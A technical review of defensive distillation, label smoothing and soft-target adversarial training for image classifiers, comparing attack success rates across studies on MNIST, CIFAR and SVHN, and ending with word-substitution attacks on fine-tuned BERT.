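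### Was it the labels or the temperature?

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues compared a teacher's labels with fixed ones (0.9 for the correct class) on MNIST. The attack succeeded 86% of the time against the network trained on fixed labels and less than 1% of the time against the one distilled from the teacher. They believed distillation did better because a teacher's probabilities contain information about how the classes relate to each other.

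The comparison does not show this, because the two networks probably differed in temperature as well as in labels. The paper does not mention raising the temperature for the network with fixed labels. At T = 1, that network's ideal logit gap is about 4.5, so its softmax is far from saturated. Training on the same fixed labels at T = 100 would make the ideal gap 451 and give each wrong class a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹⁶ after deployment. The attack would then probably have failed just as often, even though the labels contain no information about which classes are similar.

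Their own results at T = 1, where the temperature isn't raised, suggest the same thing. With a teacher's labels, the attack on MNIST succeeded 91% of the time, slightly more often than with fixed labels. This comparison isn't perfectly fair either, because an MNIST teacher at T = 1 is so confident that its labels are probably much less soft than 0.9. Still, these results show no sign that information about similar classes made the network harder to attack.

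### How attackers got through

The original attack came in two versions, and distillation stopped each for a different reason. The first uses gradients of the softmax outputs, and distillation makes these vanish. The second uses gradients of the logits, which remain usable, but it gives equal weight to all changes in the logits. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 barely affects the probabilities, while lowering one from 10 to 0 can change the predicted class. Distillation makes all the logits larger in magnitude, so changes that barely affect the probabilities can outweigh the useful ones.

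Carlini and Wagner restored the gradients of the outputs by dividing the logits by T before softmax, and they slightly changed the rule for choosing pixels. On a distilled MNIST network at T = 100, the modified attack reached its chosen class 96.4% of the time and changed about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45. They note that the comparison with the ordinary network is not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

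The same two researchers then developed stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. For a target class t, the Euclidean version looks for a small perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(max over i ≠ t of zᵢ − z_t, −κ)

where the logits are those of the altered picture, c balances the two terms, and κ sets how far the target class must lead. Because the second term uses differences between logits, saturation of softmax does not affect it. Two other versions limit the number of changed pixels and the largest change to any value. All three succeeded on every picture, with or without distillation at T = 100. The table gives the average change needed to reach a randomly chosen class.

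| Size of the change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean length | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to any value | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They conclude that distillation added almost no protection. That is a little too strong for CIFAR-10, where the last two measures rose by about 80%. But the average attack on the distilled network has a size of 0.023, or about 6/255, which is still within the usual limit of 8/255.

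They also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. As in the original study, the older attack's success fell steeply as the temperature rose. But the distance to the adversarial examples found by the new attack was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had made the older attack fail without moving the adversarial examples further from the original images.

A transfer attack independently confirmed this. Raising κ produces examples that an ordinary network misclassifies with high confidence, and these transfer better. Nearly all of them transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks at κ = 20, and to a distilled network at κ = 40, so distillation made transfer harder but did not stop it.

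### A revised method

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted the criticisms about gradient masking and transfer, and redesigned the method. They kept the temperature at 1 throughout. The first network learns from one-hot targets and then classifies each training picture 20 times with dropout on, so that each run gives different logits. The variance of the logits over these runs, σ(x), measures how uncertain the network is about picture x.

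The second network has an extra outlier class for suspicious pictures. Its training targets are

- correct class: 1 − w σ(x)/σ_max
- outlier class: w σ(x)/σ_max
- every other class: 0

where σ_max is the largest variance found and w is a weight, set to 0.9. The more uncertain the first network was, the more probability goes to the outlier class. A further term in the loss is meant to protect against very small perturbations.

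These targets retain only one number per picture from the teacher's output. They still vary from picture to picture, but the revised method has removed the information about similar classes, which the original paper had credited for the defence's success.

On MNIST, the new network had 97.28% clean accuracy, compared with 98.41% for an undefended one, and sent fewer than 1% of clean digits to the outlier class. It correctly classified or rejected a large share of the digits altered by two older attacks when the perturbations had a Euclidean length below 4. The stronger optimisation attack could still evade it at some settings. Attacks computed on other networks did about as well as white-box attacks, which suggests less masking than before. Papernot and McDaniel call the evaluation preliminary and suggest combining the method with adversarial training. The evidence comes from only one easy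 dataset. The scores also count a rejected picture as a success, so they are not comparable with ordinary robust accuracy.

### Vanishing gradients and misleading ones

Defensive distillation and label smoothing both make weak attacks fail, but distillation saturates the softmax, while smoothing keeps it unsaturated. Distillation at T = 100 produces logit gaps in the hundreds, so the attacker's gradient rounds to zero and the attack leaves the input unchanged. With smoothing, the attack changes the input, but often in a direction that doesn't cause a misclassification.

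The attacker therefore has to adapt differently to each kind of network. On a distilled network, the attacker can divide the logits by T or use a loss based on logit differences. On Fu and colleagues' smoothed network, changing the loss barely helped, and the attacker needed larger steps or more varied starting points. A defender who checks only for vanishing gradients would miss the problem in a smoothed network.

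The distinction is not absolute. Papernot and McDaniel reported in 2016 that defensive distillation also resisted FGSM. Dividing the logits by T should have made that attack work too, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that it did not, without explaining why. The gradient at the original image may point in an unhelpful direction on distilled networks too. If so, a single step would fail even with the gradient restored.

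### Do smoothed teachers teach worse?

Training the teacher with label smoothing combines the two methods, but Müller and colleagues found that this can raise the student's error. On MNIST, a teacher trained on one-hot targets with dropout had an error of 0.67%, and its student had an error of 0.74%. Training the teacher with smoothing instead of dropout lowered its error to 0.59% but raised its student's to 0.91%.

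They then distilled a 56-layer network into a smaller one on CIFAR-10. To compare labels of equal softness, they averaged the total probability that the teacher gave to wrong classes and multiplied it by K/(K − 1), which converts it to an equivalent α. Students of a teacher trained on one-hot labels, distilled at various temperatures, all did better than students trained directly with label smoothing. Students of smoothed teachers did no better than those trained directly, and sometimes did worse. The tight clusters described earlier may explain why. If all cats lie equally far from every other class, the teacher's label for a cat contains little information beyond its class.

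*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* disputed the general conclusion. With distillation at T = 1 on ImageNet, an 18-layer student reached 71.8% accuracy with a smoothed teacher and 71.4% with an ordinary one. The paper attributes this gain to the wider separation between similar classes described earlier. It also found that smoothing lost little information, lowering the variance of a 50-layer teacher's probabilities within each class by only about 3%. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the student's gain was larger (77.1% to 78.4%), but the smoothed teacher was also 1.6 points more accurate there, which may account for some of the gain.

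Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, traced the disagreement to temperature. They distilled 50-layer teachers, trained with α = 0 or α = 0.1, at several temperatures. The table gives the students' accuracy.

| T | ImageNet, 18 layers: ordinary / smoothed teacher | ImageNet, 50 layers: ordinary / smoothed teacher | Birds, 18 layers: ordinary / smoothed teacher |
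|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% / 71.6% | 76.5% / 77.0% | 80.2% / 80.9% |
| 2 | 71.3% / 68.4% | 76.2% / 76.1% | 80.8% / 80.4% |
| 3 | 69.6% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 75.8% | 80.8% / 78.2% |
| 64 | 66.2% / 65.5% | 74.3% / 74.6% | 73.6% / 67.2% |

At T = 1 the smoothed teacher was slightly better every time. At higher temperatures it was usually worse for the smaller students, but not for the 50-layer student on ImageNet, so temperature is not the only factor. Chandrasegaran and colleagues argue that a higher temperature does harm by making the student's features for similar classes more alike, which cancels the benefit of the extra separation. For example, even a smoothed teacher gives a standard poodle some extra probability of being a miniature poodle, and a higher temperature brings that value closer to the probability of the correct breed. They recommend T = 1 with smoothed teachers.

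A simple calculation suggests that lost information also matters. On ImageNet, a teacher at the label-smoothing optimum for α = 0.1 has a logit gap of 9.1. Dividing this gap by a temperature of T = 3 leaves the correct class with only about 2% of the probability and spreads the other 98% over 999 classes. The labels of a teacher trained without smoothing also flatten at T = 3, but they keep more of the differences between wrong classes, much of which smoothing removes.

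Temperature explains Müller and colleagues' MNIST result, because their student matched the teacher's logits directly, which is equivalent to using a high temperature. It does not fully explain their CIFAR-10 result, because there they used smoothed teachers at T = 1. They compared these with an ordinary teacher at several temperatures, whereas Chandrasegaran and colleagues compared teachers at the same temperature. When each teacher in the table is used at its best temperature, smoothing always helps, but by at most half a point. A smoothed teacher is therefore safe at T = 1 in these settings, though the CIFAR-10 result shows it can still be a poor choice.

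Ordinary teachers can lose information too. *Enriching Knowledge Distillation with Intra-Class Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues that as training pulls pictures of the same class together, the teacher's labels may no longer reflect the differences between them. The paper adds a term to the teacher's loss to keep them further apart. All these studies aim to improve accuracy on ordinary pictures, so they don't settle whether a smoothed teacher makes its student easier to attack.

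### Random temperatures for the wrong classes

Distillation has since returned as a defence that combines a teacher's labels with random wrong-class values. *E-SMAD* (Naseem, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains several students, three in its main example, and averages their logits. It gives each class its own temperature when computing a student's labels. The correct class always gets the lowest temperature, and the wrong classes get the others in a random order that differs for each student. The students therefore learn different versions of the same teacher's labels.

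With separate temperatures, adding the same number to all of a teacher's logits changes the labels, though it normally has no effect. Suppose the logits are 8 for cat and 4 for dog, with temperatures of 1 and 2. Softmax then receives 8 and 2, and dog gets e⁻⁶, or 0.25%, of cat's probability. If both logits were 10 higher, the teacher's own probabilities would be the same, but softmax would receive 18 and 7, and this would fall to 0.002%. With negative logits, a wrong class can even get the highest probability. For example, logits of −2 for cat, the correct class, and −6 for dog, with temperatures of 1 and 4, become −2 and −1.5. The labels thus depend partly on an arbitrary offset in the teacher's logits, not only on how similar the classes are.

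Naseem and colleagues report lower attack success on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 under FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner. They describe the method as competitive with other ensembles, including Pang and colleagues' ensemble, whose members are trained to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes. Tramèr and colleagues had circumvented that ensemble in 2020, after it had withstood much the same attacks, so matching it is weak evidence of robustness.

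## Does softening help within adversarial training?

Label smoothing cannot replace adversarial training, but engineers can combine the two by attacking each training image as usual and then training the network towards a soft target instead of a one-hot one. On CIFAR-10, smoothing all labels equally usually adds less than one percentage point of robust accuracy under strong attacks, while smoothing labels more for the hardest images adds about two. Labels from a robust teacher network have added more, but the studies that report this also changed other things, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

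### Why certainty can be the wrong target

Adversarial training alters a picture of a cat to lower the probability the network assigns to "cat", then trains the network to assign that label 100% probability. This target is reasonable for a clear picture, which still has plenty of cat features after the attack, but less so for a blurred one that the attack has pushed across the boundary between cat and dog. The network may be able to meet the target for the blurred picture only by memorising it.

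A rough calculation shows how overconfidence increases a network's loss. Suppose a network classifies 54% of attacked pictures correctly, cannot tell which ones, and makes its mistakes evenly over the other nine classes. If it always gives its top class a probability of 0.99, its average cross-entropy loss is 3.13. The loss is lowest, at 1.70, when that probability is 0.54. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that mild smoothing helps for a similar reason. Adversarially trained networks classify only about 80% to 85% of clean pictures correctly, and smoothing brings their confidence closer to that accuracy.

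Memorisation is also one explanation for robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test pictures late in training while still rising on training pictures. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). Its robust accuracy on test pictures peaked at 47.8% just after the halfway point and ended at 42.5%. The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best under attack on held-out pictures. According to Pang and colleagues, early stopping alone matches almost all the improvements to adversarial training proposed by 2020. Soft targets therefore have to improve on an early-stopped network to show that softening helps.

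### The same smoothing for every picture

Pang and colleagues adversarially trained two networks on CIFAR-10 at five smoothing strengths and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255. The strengths are given as printed in the paper. If they follow the other convention, 0.4 corresponds to α = 0.44.

| Smoothing | 18 layers: PGD | 18 layers: AutoAttack | WideResNet: PGD | WideResNet: AutoAttack |
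|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.6% | 48.5% | 56.6% | 52.2% |
| 0.1 | 54.0% | 48.8% | 56.9% | 52.7% |
| 0.2 | 54.2% | 49.2% | 57.3% | 53.0% |
| 0.3 | 54.3% | 49.2% | 57.6% | 52.7% |
| 0.4 | 54.1% | 48.8% | 57.6% | 52.7% |

Label smoothing raises accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.7 points on the small network and 0.8 on the large one, and clean accuracy hardly changes. On the large network, raising the smoothing strength from 0.2 to 0.4 improves the PGD score by 0.3 points but lowers the AutoAttack score by the same amount. A larger gap of this kind revealed the weakness of smoothing without adversarial training, and Pang and colleagues warn that smoothing can mask gradients. They recommend a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Ma and colleagues, who used a strength of 0.5 within adversarial training, had found no real gain.

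Other training settings matter much more than smoothing. Raising the weight decay on the same large network from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased its AutoAttack score from 46.4% to 52.2%. With a still larger network and a smoother activation function, smoothing at 0.1 changed the score from 53.64% to 53.66%, and smoothing at 0.2 lowered it to 53.39%. Researchers who add smoothing and adjust weight decay in the same study could easily attribute a gain to the wrong change.

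Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, found even less benefit. They kept one-hot labels for the training attack and smoothed only the targets for the weight update. Without smoothing, ten training runs averaged 50.8% under a strong mixture of attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.23. At five strengths from 0.01 to 0.2, the smoothed networks scored between 50.3% and 51.3%, in no particular order. (The printed formula for the target omits a division by the number of classes. With it restored, their strength is α.)

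Adversarial training benefits from extra data, so Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images from the web and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. Softening these pseudo-labels lowered robust accuracy from 58.4% to between 57.7% and 58.1%, depending on the strength of smoothing, and they call the effect detrimental. Smoothing had seemed most likely to help here, because some of the pseudo-labels must be wrong and softening them should limit the damage. The drops are small, at one to three times the usual variation between runs, but they occurred at all five strengths tested.

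### Softening the hard pictures most

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that uniform smoothing fails because only some pictures need it. They reason that an attack makes hard pictures much harder but easy ones only slightly harder, so a network can fit the hard ones only by memorising them.

They start with a two-class linear classifier. If a picture lies at distance d on the correct side of the decision boundary, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The size of the loss gradient, which they use as a measure of difficulty, is then proportional to 1 − σ(d) for pictures of similar overall size. An attack reduces d by ε. Take a hard picture at distance 1, an easy one at distance 5 and ε = 1:

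| | Hard picture | Easy picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.269 | 0.007 | 0.262 |
| After the attack | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.482 |

They prove that the difference always grows as long as ε is less than the average of the two distances.

In experiments with real networks, they ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures by how often a network misclassified them during training, then trained new networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest. With ordinary training, the two sets were almost equally useful, giving 78.5% and 77.6% accuracy on clean test pictures. With adversarial training, the easy set gave 61.6% accuracy on clean pictures and 39.6% under attack, while the hard set gave 19.9% on clean pictures and 8.7% under attack, which is below the 10% that guessing would achieve.

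Removing the hardest 10,000 pictures from the full training set also raised robust accuracy, from 51.8% to 53.4%, though clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the easiest 10,000 instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%. In another test, Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest pictures. Robust accuracy at the end of training barely changed (46.1% to 45.7%), whereas removing those pictures raised it to 48.8%. The correct labels of these pictures therefore did almost nothing for robustness. Memorised random labels did serious damage in the earlier experiments with ordinary training, but in those experiments both typical and odd pictures had random labels.

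To explain this, Lee and colleagues suppose that an ordinary picture contains a reliable feature that survives attack. A hard picture has only a quirk, which the network can use to memorise the picture in training. Such quirks help a little on new hard pictures, but an attack can reverse them. With m ordinary and n hard pictures, an adversarially trained linear classifier weights the reliable feature and the quirks in the ratio m to n. If a fifth of the pictures are hard, the quirks get a quarter of the weight of the reliable feature. In this model, each further hard picture lowers robust accuracy. That result follows directly from assuming that hard pictures contain nothing reliable, which is too strong for real data. Removing up to 20% of CIFAR-10 helped, but removing more began to hurt.

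That threshold is difficult to find, and it varies with the dataset and with ε. Lee and colleagues therefore replace removal with a graded rule. For the first 90 epochs they count mᵢ, the number of times the network misclassifies picture i without any attack. From then on, the correct class loses

sᵢ = s_max · (mᵢ − m_min) / (m_max − m_min)

and the wrong classes share it equally. The easiest picture keeps its one-hot target and the hardest loses s_max, which is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 (α ≈ 0.56). A picture halfway between them gets 0.75 for its correct class and about 0.03 for each other class. The rule takes effect ten epochs before the learning rate drops, which is when memorisation of the hard pictures normally begins.

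Lee and colleagues' proof does not establish their claim that the best amount of certainty is proportional to how much of the reliable feature a picture contains. The quantity they optimise is linear in the certainty given to each picture, and each certainty must lie between 0.5 and 1, so the optimum is at the ends of that range. The best rule in their model gives some pictures full certainty and others none, which in a two-class problem amounts to removing the hard pictures. The support for a graded rule therefore comes from the experiments.

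### How well the graded rule works

The table gives robust accuracy at about 8/255 under adaptive auto attack, a strong attack that adapts its choice of starting points. On CIFAR-10, uniform smoothing takes the same total probability from the correct classes as the graded rule (about 0.1 per picture), so the two differ in where they apply it. The totals match less closely on some of the other datasets. TRADES is a common variant of adversarial training, and STL-10 is a small set of larger pictures.

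| Dataset and training | One-hot | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | Graded smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 51.8% | 52.6% | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 54.1% | 54.6% | 54.0% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 27.4% | 28.1% | 27.7% | 29.3% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.1% | 29.0% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| SVHN, standard | 35.2% | 40.9% | 38.4% | 42.0% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 47.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% | 49.1% |
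| STL-10, standard | 33.1% | 33.2% | 32.1% | 34.8% |
| STL-10, TRADES | 33.2% | 34.9% | 34.0% | 36.1% |

Graded smoothing is best in all eight rows, while uniform smoothing beats one-hot targets in only four. The 2.2-point gain on CIFAR-10 is large compared with the variation Gowal and colleagues measured between runs of the same architecture. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 87.1%.

TRADES trains the network to classify the clean picture correctly and to give the attacked picture nearly the same probabilities as the clean one. Those probabilities already act as a soft target for the attacked picture, which may be why softening its labels further adds only 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.

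SVHN is an exception. Uniform smoothing raised the standard network's score under PGD by 13 points, from 52.9% to 66.2%, but by only three points under the stronger attack. Most of the improvement under PGD therefore came from PGD failing to find adversarial examples that existed. Graded smoothing widened the gap between the two attacks, scoring 76.5% under PGD and 42.0% under the stronger attack. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles gradient masking, which they had tried to reduce by keeping the soft targets out of the training attack. They regard graded smoothing's 6.8-point gain under the stronger attack as real, because they expect that attack to find adversarial examples despite the masking.

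That may be right, but the stronger attack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and when two attacks disagree by 34 points, a third could well lower it further. Removing the hardest 10% of pictures gave 5.7 of the 6.8 points, and the gap between the attacks was under 15 points, smaller than the one-hot network's gap. So on SVHN, most of the benefit is available without softening.

There is no such warning sign on CIFAR-10, where the gap between the attacks is four to six points with or without smoothing. Lee and colleagues also ran an ensemble that includes margin decomposition, the attack that broke earlier smoothed networks, and it barely changed either score (51.9% for one-hot targets and 54.1% for the graded rule). Under RayS, which uses only the predicted class, the graded rule still scored a point higher.

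Lee and colleagues tested how much of the gain comes from softness and how much from giving hard pictures less weight. In one control, they kept one-hot targets but reduced the weight of each picture's loss in line with its difficulty. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.8% to 53.2%, compared with 54.0% for graded targets, so the lower weighting accounts for about 1.4 of the 2.2 points gained. Graded targets preserved clean accuracy better (87.1% against 86.1%).

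The gain also shrinks on stronger baselines. Adding the rule to a method that perturbs the network's weights during training raised robust accuracy from 55.5% to 56.1%, and from 57.3% to 57.8% when training included a million extra generated pictures. In the second experiment, softening only the labels of the extra pictures brought most of the benefit, the opposite of what Gowal and colleagues found with uniform smoothing. Gowal and colleagues used the extra pictures that a classifier had scored most confidently, so many were probably easy, and Lee and colleagues report that smoothing only easy pictures lowers robust accuracy. That would explain the conflict, though the two studies also used different extra data.

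### Letting a network choose the labels

Instead of counting mistakes, engineers can let a network decide how uncertain each target should be. Defensive distillation failed because its apparent strength came from saturated outputs, but a teacher can also provide labels for adversarial training. Wei and colleagues give the usual loss for a student with weights θ and a teacher with weights θ₀:

(1 − λ) · CE(f(θ, x + δ), y) + λ · KL(f(θ, x + δ)/T, f(θ₀, x + δ)/T)

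Here CE is cross-entropy with the true label, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at temperature T. The teacher is given the attacked picture x + δ, not the clean one, so it can output less confident probabilities specifically for pictures that the attack has made ambiguous, which no fixed smoothing rule can do.

A widely cited version, by Tianlong Chen and colleagues, uses two teachers, one adversarially trained and one ordinary, and also averages the student's weights during training. Wei and colleagues cite, for example, an improvement in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. Wei and colleagues' own network scored close to 41% at the end of training and close to 48% at its peak, so much of the gain may come from avoiding robust overfitting, which early stopping also does.

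Lee and colleagues' comparison starts from a stronger baseline. They trained each method for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. Self-adaptive training and temporal ensembling are forms of self-distillation that use a running average of the network's own past predictions as labels, so an image whose predicted class keeps changing during training gets a soft target. Neither method requires training a separate teacher.

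| Training | Clean | PGD | Adaptive auto attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot targets | 87.2% | 56.4% | 51.8% |
| Temporal ensembling | 85.8% | 58.3% | 52.8% |
| Self-adaptive training | 86.9% | 57.5% | 52.9% |
| Two teachers and weight averaging | 88.3% | 57.9% | 53.5% |
| Graded smoothing | 86.2% | 58.1% | 54.0% |
| Graded smoothing and weight averaging | 87.1% | 60.1% | 55.9% |

The two-teacher method gains 1.7 points under the strong attack, but the labels may account for little of this. Gowal and colleagues found that a similar kind of weight averaging alone raised robust accuracy from 50.8% to 52.3%, with one-hot targets and the same architecture. In the last row, averaging adds 1.9 points to graded smoothing. Testing the teachers' labels would require a row with averaging and one-hot targets, which is missing here. The simple mistake count does at least as well as the self-distilled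 labels, so there is no sign that more detailed labels make a network more robust.

Distillation from a larger network (the teacher) has produced bigger differences. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for training small networks (the students). In RSLAD, the teacher labels the clean picture, and the student learns to give that label to both the clean and the attacked version. In AdaAD, the teacher also labels the attacked picture, and the training attack searches for the altered picture on which student and teacher disagree most. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack.

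| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.4% | 44.4% | 21.8% |
| TRADES | 48.2% | 46.3% | 23.6% |
| RSLAD | 51.3% | 50.7% | 26.5% |
| AdaAD | 50.9% | 48.8% | 26.6% |

RSLAD's gain over TRADES is about three points on the ResNet-18s, whereas uniform smoothing gained less than one point under strong attacks on either dataset in the tests above. The larger gain is probably not all due to softness. The CIFAR-10 teacher was a WideResNet trained with TRADES, and Pang and colleagues measured about 52% for their own network of that kind, so the student nearly matches a much larger model. RSLAD's teacher is given only the clean picture, so the target does not become less certain in response to the attack. The student may be benefiting from the larger network's better predictions on the training pictures. Training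 the student on uniformly smoothed targets with the same average softness would help separate the two effects.

### Features that classes share

Wei and colleagues propose a different reason why soft labels help. Some features belong to several classes, as wheels do to automobiles and trucks. Wheels help to tell an automobile from a cat, but they also raise the truck logit. Early in adversarial training, using wheels lowers the loss. Later, when the loss is low, a one-hot target penalises even the small probability that wheels add to the truck class, so the network stops relying on them and uses features that only automobiles have, such as the roof. An attacker then has fewer features to overcome. A soft label that gives the truck class a little probability removes the pressure to stop using wheels.

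To measure sharing, they multiplied each feature just below the logits by its weight for the correct class, averaged the results over all attacked pictures of each class, and compared these averages between classes. Their score is the sum of the positive similarities. The table gives this score and the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks trained at three perturbation limits.

| Stage of training | Sharing at 8/255 | Sharing at 12/255 | Sharing at 16/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 12/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
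|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 36.9% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
| Best epoch | 25.6 | 18.9 | 17.5 | 47.8% | 38.7% | 31.3% |
| Last epoch | 9.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 42.5% | 34.1% | 28.1% |

Sharing rises and falls with robust accuracy at every limit. With distillation, the network's best and last versions had similar scores, and there was little overfitting. The same fall after the best epoch appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and in a vision transformer.

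This is only a correlation, and a loose one. At 8/255, the network shares features almost twice as much at epoch 10 as at the last epoch, but it is less robust then. Memorisation could also cause both changes, since a network that recognises individual pictures has less need for features that many pictures share. An experiment that forced a network to keep its shared features under one-hot targets would be better evidence.

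A small model shows how a loss can discourage a useful feature. There are three classes, A, B and C. Each has a feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. A feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an absent one is zero. Every logit is w₁ times the class's own feature plus w₂ times its two shared ones. For a picture of class A, the gap between the logits of A and B is

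w₁(own_A − own_B) + w₂(shared_AC − shared_BC)

because the feature that A and B share cancels out. An attacker who can move each feature by ε reduces both brackets by 2ε. On average, A's own feature therefore contributes w₁(μ − 2ε). The attacker can also choose between B and C, and will pick whichever of A's two shared features happens to be weaker. The weaker of two such random values averages μ − σ/√π, so the shared features contribute only w₂(μ − σ/√π − 2ε). If ε exceeds (μ − σ/√π)/2, this is negative and training sets w₂ to zero. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, that happens above ε = 0.36, whereas A's own feature remains useful up to 0.5.

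Wei and colleagues prove that a positive w₂, up to the size of w₁, would still make the right answer more likely under attack. The training loss favours a large average gap, but robust accuracy depends on how often the gap stays above zero, and a second clue keeps it there more often. They also prove that adding a label-smoothing term raises the threshold at which the network stops using the shared features.

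The proof uses uniform smoothing, but the experiments use a teacher's labels. If the model in the proof described real networks well, uniform smoothing should also help noticeably, but it added less than a point in the tests by Pang and colleagues. This is possibly because uniform smoothing treats an automobile as equally likely to be a cat or a truck, although only the truck shares its wheels. That explanation fits the idea that a teacher's labels are better, but nobody has shown that the network's use of shared features explains the difference.

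### The worst class

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes, which matters because an attacker who can choose which pictures to alter will choose the least robust class. Zhao and colleagues report that a standard adversarially trained ResNet-18 had an average accuracy of 46.4% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but an accuracy of only 16.8% on its worst class.

They found that the softness of each class's targets affects this gap. In one experiment, they first lowered the correct class's target value by 0.2 for every picture, then changed the reduction to 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones. Under PGD, accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average hardly changed (52.1% to 52.4%). Sharper targets have a stronger effect on training, so the hard classes had a larger share of the influence on what the network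 learned.

Their full method starts from RSLAD and gives each class its own teacher temperature. After every epoch, the temperature of class k changes to

τₖ − η (Rₖ − R̄) / max |Rⱼ − R̄|

where Rₖ is the student's average loss on attacked pictures of class k, R̄ is the mean over all classes, the maximum runs over the classes, and η is 0.1. A class with an above-average loss gets a lower temperature and so a sharper label. The temperature normally stays between 0.5 and 5. For the teacher's earlier cat picture, with logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for the rest, these limits would put the target for cat at 0.98 and 0.22.

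| Network | RSLAD: average | RSLAD: worst | Class temperatures: average | Class temperatures: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.3% | 25.5% | 50.3% | 31.0% |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 50.7% | 23.9% | 48.7% | 30.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 26.5% | 3.7% | 25.4% | 5.6% |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | 26.3% | 3.3% | 24.6% | 6.7% |

All these figures are under AutoAttack. "Worst" means the worst class on CIFAR-10 and the worst tenth of the classes on CIFAR-100. The method lowers average accuracy by one to two points, but on CIFAR-10 it raises the worst class's accuracy by about six points to 31%, which is still poor protection.

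Zhao and colleagues sharpen the targets of hard classes, while Lee and colleagues soften those of hard pictures. The two rules conflict because hard pictures come mostly from hard classes. Yet the graded rule helped the hard classes more than the others. It raised the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training from 36.0% to 39.4% on the five hardest classes (bird, cat, deer, dog and frog) and from 67.6% to 68.7% on the other five.

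The two results are compatible if a hard class contains both typical pictures, which teach the network something that survives an attack, and odd ones, which it can only memorise. Sharpening the whole class would then strengthen what the network learns from the typical pictures, and softening the odd ones would stop them from interfering. A result from Lee and colleagues complicates this account. Removing the hardest tenth of each class separately raised robust accuracy under TRADES only from 54.1% to 54.2%, whereas removing the hardest tenth overall raised it to 54.6%. Much of the benefit therefore came from removing more pictures from the hard classes, not just the oddest pictures in every class. Neither group tried combining sharper targets for a hard class's typical pictures with softer ones for its outliers.

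## Do the results carry over to text, malware and privacy attacks?

An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but there is no intermediate step between two words, or between requesting an app permission and not requesting it. Attacks on text classifiers and malware detectors therefore often search through discrete changes, using only the model's output scores. Softened targets have brought small gains against such attacks, and masked gradients alone cannot explain these gains because the attacks don't use gradients. The results are worse for privacy, where ordinary smoothing tends to help an attacker reconstruct training data and the negative smoothing proposed as a remedy masks gradients.

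### Swapping words

In *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, Yang, Roth and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the 2018 language model BERT with either one-hot targets or label smoothing at α = 0.45, then attacked up to 1,000 test texts per dataset. SST-2 and Yelp contain positive and negative reviews, AG News contains news on four topics, and SNLI contains sentence pairs sorted into three classes by how one sentence bears on the other.

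The TextFooler and BAE attacks use only the model's outputs. They estimate which words matter most to the prediction and try replacements until the prediction changes. SemAttack and a second white-box method, called gradient search here, use the model's gradients to choose the words. The table gives the share of correctly classified texts that each attack turned into errors, without and with smoothing.

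| Dataset | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.4% / 88.9% | 57.1% / 53.4% | 86.4% / 54.1% | 98.4% / 82.9% |
| Yelp | 99.3% / 92.9% | 55.4% / 45.1% | 93.6% / 36.2% | 99.9% / 87.0% |
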